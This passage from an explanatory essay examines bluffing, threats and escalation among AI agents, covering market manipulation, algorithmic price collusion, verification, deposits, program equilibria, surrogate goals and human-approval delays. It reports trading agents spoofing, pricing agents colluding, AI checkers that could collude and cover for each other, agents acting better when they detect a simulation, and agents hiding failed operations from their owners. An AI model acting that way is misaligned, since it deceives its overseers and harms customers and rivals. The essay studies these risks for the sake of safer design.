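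*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes from several simulations that trading agents often spoof, and that this makes prices less accurate and more volatile. That may be true of agents trained purely for profit. But in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 carried out ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions and set off no spoofing alerts, only alerts for trading with themselves.

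A trader can also manipulate a price without bluffing. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a market where many small purchases push the price up further than a few large sales push it down. The agent learned to profit from this difference after limited training, unless prices were very volatile. All its trades were real, so a rule against orders that traders mean to cancel would not have covered them.

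### Spirals and crashes

Escalation in markets can take the form of a price war, a spiral of rising bids or a crash, and it can happen without threats. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program apparently set its price at 1.27 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 0.998 times the first's, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. The higher price peaked at $23.7 million. Eisen guessed that the seller with the higher price had no copy and planned to buy the other seller's if a customer appeared. If so, that seller was falsely claiming to have a copy, but the pricing rules caused the spiral.

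The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was far more serious. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its selling to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

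In one stretch of 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 futures contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. The disruption in individual shares lasted longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier.

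The official report attributes the crash to the selling program, the rapid resale and the withdrawal of buyers, rather than to bluffing. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing in the same futures market. American authorities said his fake orders had contributed to the crash, but how much they mattered is still disputed. The crash shows that automated traders can drive each other into a collapse before anyone has time to understand it. Fake orders could make such a collapse worse by making it look as if there are more buyers than there are.

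### Threats that keep prices high

Price wars hurt sellers, but customers get low prices while they last, so a threat that prevents one may harm customers. Suppose two online sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 for one week, and in a price war each earns 2 a week. If the rival threatens to answer any price cut with a four-week price war, a seller that undercuts gains 8 in the first week but loses 8 × 4 = 32 over the next four if the threat is real. The threat keeps the price high when the seller thinks it is more than 25% likely to be real.

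The rival would also lose 32 by fighting a price war instead of returning to the high price, so its threat may well be a bluff. If nobody tests the threat, the sellers avoid a price war and their customers overpay for as long as the high price lasts.

Learning programs can develop threats to retaliate against price cuts without communicating, and they sometimes carry them out. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, and the prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over the following rounds. Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that pricing agents based on GPT-4 also kept prices high, partly to avoid a price war. An agent with that aim may keep its price high even if its rival has never threatened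 a price war.

Some evidence of the same effect comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit programs slowly learning that price cuts don't raise profits.

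## What would make bluffing less dangerous?

When bluffing leads to a fight, it usually does so in stages. Weak parties claim strength they lack, rivals learn to doubt such claims, and eventually a rival defies a threat that was real. A caught bluffer may also lash out, or a frightened rival may strike first. Different measures interrupt different stages, and some that help at one stage make another worse.

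### Checking claims of strength

In the game of threats, nobody would fight if the challenger could check each threat before acting. Checking also helps in the bargaining example, where A's low offer had a 30% chance of leading to war. If A could check B's strength, it would offer 50 to a strong B and 20 to a weak B. B would do as well as before, A's average would rise from 65 to 71, and there would be no war.

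A neutral laboratory could test a claimed cyber capability by building a copy of the intruder's servers, letting the guard attack it, and publishing only whether the attack worked. But the laboratory might learn the flaw that the attack exploits, and so might anyone who broke into the laboratory.

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust a laboratory. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2023 Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues used such proofs to show that they could trigger known flaws in real programs, including the encryption library OpenSSL, without revealing the inputs that did so. If a guard backed its threat with such a proof, the intruder would still learn which program to examine, and a good enough model might then find the flaw quickly. The proof also wouldn't show that the guard can reach the intruder's servers.

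Proving that a capability is absent is harder, as Iraq found in 2002. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a state that wants to show that its AI can't threaten a rival's survival. The state would have to show that its known systems lack the dangerous abilities and that it has no secret systems. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track much of the country's computing power. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply retrain it after an inspection to undo its refusals.

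Removing doubt about a defender's strength can also remove a deterrent. When a fight would reduce the challenger's payoff by 5, every weak defender bluffs and the challenger attacks nobody. If it could reliably check defenders' strength, it would attack the 80 out of 100 that are weak. In the model they surrender, but real defenders sometimes resist even when they are weak. If a quarter of the weak defenders did, checking would cause 20 fights.

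Making the checks voluntary wouldn't protect weak defenders, because every strong defender would ask for a check and refusing one would reveal weakness. Checking is safest where the two sides can strike a deal afterwards, or where challengers already defy many threats.

### Records and deposits

A public record of what each agent announced and then did would raise the penalty for a caught bluff, which would make challengers test threats less often.

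Agents that deal with many strangers can't rely on their own memories to judge them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player can gain at the others' expense. In a single round with nothing added to encourage cooperation, the models consistently defected. Playing repeatedly with the same partner encouraged cooperation, but cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. In the reputation version, players saw a new partner's history and sometimes the histories of that partner's earlier partners. Those additional histories matter because a player who defected may have been punishing a partner's earlier defection.

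A record of threats would have a similar problem. If the rival obeyed a threat, the record would list it as unfulfilled, even though it may have been genuine. Only bluffs that someone called would reliably show up in the record. The record would have to be tied to the agent's owner, who could otherwise escape it by renaming the agent. It would also need to allow for accidents, which looked like deception in Payne's games. And an agent might carry out a threat that it would have been wiser to drop, in order to protect a valuable record.

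Defenders could back their threats with money as well as reputation. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) starts with a shopkeeper who promises a refund if a product proves defective. The refund protects the customer and makes the shopkeeper's advice more believable. A defender could similarly put down a deposit that it loses if its threat proves empty.

Requiring a deposit with each threat can make fights rarer, but how much it reduces bluffing depends on who gets an exposed bluffer's deposit. In the game of threats with the original numbers, a deposit of 2 cuts fights from 10% to 5% of games, whether the deposit is destroyed or goes to the challenger. If it is destroyed, half of weak defenders still bluff. If it goes to the challenger, only one in six does, because the challenger gains more by exposing a bluffer and so tolerates fewer bluffs.

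Geffner also finds that if both sides choose their promised payments at the same time, their combined payoff can end up lower than in any equilibrium without payments. This can't happen if the side with the private information commits first, though the best outcome may then be out of reach. Either way, somebody must hold the money and establish the truth afterwards. That's feasible for companies, but a criminal group won't leave a deposit, and no court could collect one from a nuclear power.

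### Binding agreements

A contract can remove the incentive to attack. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its victim 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Players could also delegate their decisions to a mediator that cooperates for both if both delegate and defects for a player that delegates alone. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models.

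Contracts need an enforcer, but in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for players to cooperate without one. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a "program equilibrium" if neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz's example, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Two copies therefore cooperate, and if one player switches to a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects. But two CliqueBots will also defect against each other if their code differs by a single space.

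*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tolerant program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find that proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists, so both programs find it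 and cooperate.

If agents could read each other's code, they could detect many bluffs about resolve, because a rival could see whether the guard's program contains an instruction to retaliate. The rival couldn't necessarily see whether the attack tool works, so bluffs about capability would still be possible.

Language models read such programs fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. A model that misreads one program in eight would still misjudge many threats.

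Openness can also help AI agents collude. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that received more information about each other cooperated more. The researchers treat this cooperation as collusion, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work might cover for each other instead. Openness could similarly help sellers' pricing programs keep prices high.

### Testing a copy of the opponent

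A player who can't interpret an opponent's program may be able to run a copy of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 and is considering an AI investment assistant from a company called Bobble. An honest assistant would make a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble would split. But Bobble could also program the assistant to steal the whole $150,000. Alice expects this, so she keeps her money in the bank.

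Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and see what it will do. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice simulates the assistant five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation gets cheaper, Bobble cheats less often, but Alice keeps simulating at the same rate.

The same idea works in the game of threats. Suppose the challenger can check whether a threat is real, but doing so lowers its payoff by 0.1. It will be willing to check if at least one threat in ten is a bluff, so in equilibrium only about two of the 80 weak defenders bluff. The challenger checks half of all threats, backs off from the rest, and attacks only the bluffers it finds.

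| Game of threats (*q* = 0.2, *V* = 1, *c* = 2, *k* = 1) | Weak defenders that bluff | Games that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|
| No extra measure | 50% | 10% |
| Deposit of 2, destroyed if the threat is empty | 50% | 5% |
| Deposit of 2, paid to the challenger if the threat is empty | 17% | 5% |
| Challenger can simulate the defender for 0.1 | 3% | 0% |

These results assume a perfect simulation. In practice, the other side could hand over fake code or change the real code later. An agent might also detect that it is in a simulation and behave better there.

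Simulation can hurt both sides too. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two business partners make a profit, and one keeps the money in an account with a password. If the other could simulate how their partner chose the password, they would steal the money, so the partnership would never begin. An agent that lets others simulate it in order to prove its resolve might likewise reveal its weaknesses.

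### Better promises, better threats

Binding commitments also strengthen threats. In the game of chicken, a driver whose program always goes straight will win if the other driver simulates it and sees that it won't swerve. The other driver may then be worse off for being able to simulate. But simulation removes the equilibrium in which both drivers gamble and sometimes crash.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments to a fixed action from conditional commitments, which depend on what others do. Conditional commitments are harder to build but can support more precise promises and threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that a ransomware gang would get more victims to pay if it could bind itself to restore their files. It also warns that a commitment may be believable only if no human can intervene, which gives governments a reason to remove people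 from the decision. In a network of agents, one triggered commitment could set off others.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of an arms race in commitments. If the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins a game of chicken, both will hurry to do it, and they may crash because neither waits to see what the other has done. Commitments that take effect only when both sides agree are safer, because one side can't use them to impose a demand. A designer could restrict agents to such commitments, but a determined extortionist would use software without that restriction.

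### Aiming a threat at something harmless

A surrogate goal reduces the damage when someone carries out a threat, but it doesn't discourage bluffing. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob gives his AI agent the surrogate goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her chance of getting her way is the same, but if she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

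Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the money being burned, and burning it must cost her as much as running the advertisements. If the agent cared less about the burning than about the advertisements, she would go back to the original threat. If it cared about both equally, she would still have no reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this could backfire if Alice doesn't understand the arrangement.

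Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways to give language models a surrogate goal in 101 scenarios, using older models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A simple instruction worked poorly, but splitting the task into three separate requests worked much better. The first request was to check whether the model faced a surrogate threat, the second was to translate that threat into the ordinary kind, and the third was to respond to the translation alone. Retraining GPT-3.5 on examples made its responses to the two kinds of threat slightly more alike than the three-step method did, but had more side effects. In scenarios where money was burning for reasons unrelated to threats, retraining changed the model's behaviour by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the three-step method.

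An agent that gives in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones is easy to bluff. In early tests, even strong models often did this, with threats such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, and the researchers had to tell them not to.

A surrogate goal would keep the intruder out of the database just as well, and the guard would destroy nothing if it had to retaliate. But the criminals would be tempted to tell their agent to ignore the harmless substitute, and the guard would suspect this. It is also hard to find a substitute for a threat against a city. Oesterheld and colleagues note that even ordinary threats are hard to translate when they affect third parties or when the target can respond in several ways.

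### Signals of restraint

A strong party may need to reassure its rival, because a frightened rival may attack first, as Gemini did in one of Payne's games.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals about AI into four types. A government can bind itself with public commitments, spend money it can't recover on testing facilities, accept continuing costs such as accounting for the chips in data centres, or take on costs it can reduce through its later behaviour, such as those of making AI models easier to interpret. CSET warns that openness can conflict with security, and that companies may send signals their governments didn't intend.

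Patell and Guest apply the same four types to a harder case. Suppose the United States seemed likely to develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of its rivals. A rival might start a war to prevent this, so the United States would want to promise restraint.

Spending money up front is unlikely to make the promise believable. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 50, and an aggressive American government could later gain 100 by crushing the rival. A restrained government would pay up to 50 to prevent the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 150, so it would match any payment the restrained government was willing to make. A deposit that the United States would lose if it attacked could work if it were worth more than 100. But the gains from dominance might be enormous, and powerful AI could make today's large sums seem trivial. The next government may also have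 different aims.

The strongest assurance would be a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes the feared action impossible. For example, a developer might build models that always refuse to help crush another country. But nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and the guarantee would also have to cover every later model they helped build.

Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival sees independent 50% chances that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then use it to crush the rival. The rival then sees a 12.5% risk of being crushed. If it would start a war only if that risk exceeded 10%, the United States could prevent the war by lowering the rival's estimate that it would use the advantage this way to just under 40%.

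### Instructions, settings and objectives

Governments that already use AI models for advice can change how they ask for it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeats part of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with a small open model, Mistral 7B. Copies of the model led eight countries for 14 simulated days, starting without a crisis, and chose from 27 actions. Each action had a score from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter ran each version of the simulation ten times.

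Researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. They also added short passages containing either a summary of research on escalation or a request to think privately before acting.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
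| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

When agents were asked to think about de-escalation, violent actions fell by more than 80% and nuclear actions disappeared. Lowering an agent's temperature should also make its threats easier to judge, because its responses vary less.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence for this is thin because it comes from one small model and they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. This matters because a country can lower its escalation score by giving in to every demand. A rival that learned an agent had instructions to de-escalate would also have more reason to bluff. Changing the agent's objective so that it also counts its own losses would make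 it more cautious without telling it to yield.

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six simple games. Fifteen models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases. The researchers tested five remedies on six of the models by adding a sentence or two to each scenario. Contracts increased the share of best outcomes the least, by 3 percentage points, and a mediator increased it the most, by 31.

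In scenarios based on the game of chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Each model read that the other side had bound itself to swerve, or intended to, and many models therefore went straight. A real contract would have bound both sides, so the result shows how models exploit an opponent they expect to yield. The same behavior is dangerous when a challenger mistakes a real threat for a bluff. With a mediator, each model read which action an expert recommended, so the large gain may show only that models follow advice.

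Even the format of a briefing can affect the outcome. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points.

### Slowing down the response

A delay comes at the last stage, between a threat or an alarm and the response. Suppose the shipping company's guard can counterattack immediately. If the alarm is real, the counterattack saves $2 million. If it is false, the counterattack does $30 million of damage to an innocent firm. A human supervisor would stop 80% of the mistaken counterattacks but take ten minutes. In that time, half of the real intruders would copy the database.

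If 10% of alarms are false, immediate counterattacks lose $1.2 million per alarm on average, while waiting for human approval gains $0.3 million. If only 2% are false, immediate counterattacks gain $1.36 million and waiting gains $0.86 million. Human approval is most valuable when alarms are unreliable and mistakes are very damaging, as with nuclear weapons. A sensible rule might let the guard disconnect machines immediately but require approval for anything that damages another network.

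An attacker could exploit the wait by acting within those ten minutes or by sending so many false alarms that the supervisor approves everything. A party that fears this will want to shorten the delay, and its rival may do the same. They could agree on a minimum delay, but neither could easily check that the other's software enforced it. Trading halts avoid this problem because the exchange stops everyone at once.

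A hotline makes the delay more useful. Messages between the leaders took hours during the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington and Moscow set up a direct link afterward. CSET writes that the United States benefited from it. AI agents could have a similar channel for reporting accidents. Payne's models never explicitly disclosed their accidents, so their owners would probably have to require them to. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so a report would need evidence, such as logs that the other side can check.

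### Should agents be allowed to bluff?

A developer could try to train agents never to make false threats. One objection is that rivals would exploit these agents, as poker players exploit an opponent who never bluffs.

Judging by the game of threats, the harm done by a ban on bluffing depends on the stakes. With the original numbers, weak defenders gain nothing on average by bluffing, so a ban that everyone believed in would leave them no worse off and prevent every fight. If fights were more damaging (*c* = 5), all 80 weak defenders would lose their prizes under the same ban. If challengers didn't believe in the ban, they would go on calling half of all threats, so honest agents would still have to fight.

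Experiments give each side some support. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome in 88% of Cobben and colleagues' scenarios when playing with copies of itself, but in only 67% when paired with other models. The most cooperative models generally lost the most from such pairings. But these results measure cooperation, and an honest agent can still refuse to cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to deceive their opponents where this would help, and these agents did not score substantially better than their opponents. However, the opponents could read the code that the deceptive agents had used in the previous round, which makes deception harder than in most crises.

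The argument for honesty also applies between an agent and its owner, because the owner relies on the agent to report what it has threatened, what it can do and whether something went wrong. An agent that has learned to make false claims whenever they are rewarded may also make them to its owner, for example by hiding a failed operation. An owner who can't trust these reports can't supervise the agent's threats, whether or not they are bluffs.

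One compromise would let agents stay silent about their strength but forbid them to lie about it. Officials who wanted to bluff would have to write the false threat themselves, and the agent would keep a truthful record for its own side. This would put responsibility on a person and avoid training the agent to deceive. But a rival that knew the rule would learn a lot by asking the agent directly, and one that stole the record would know which threats were empty.
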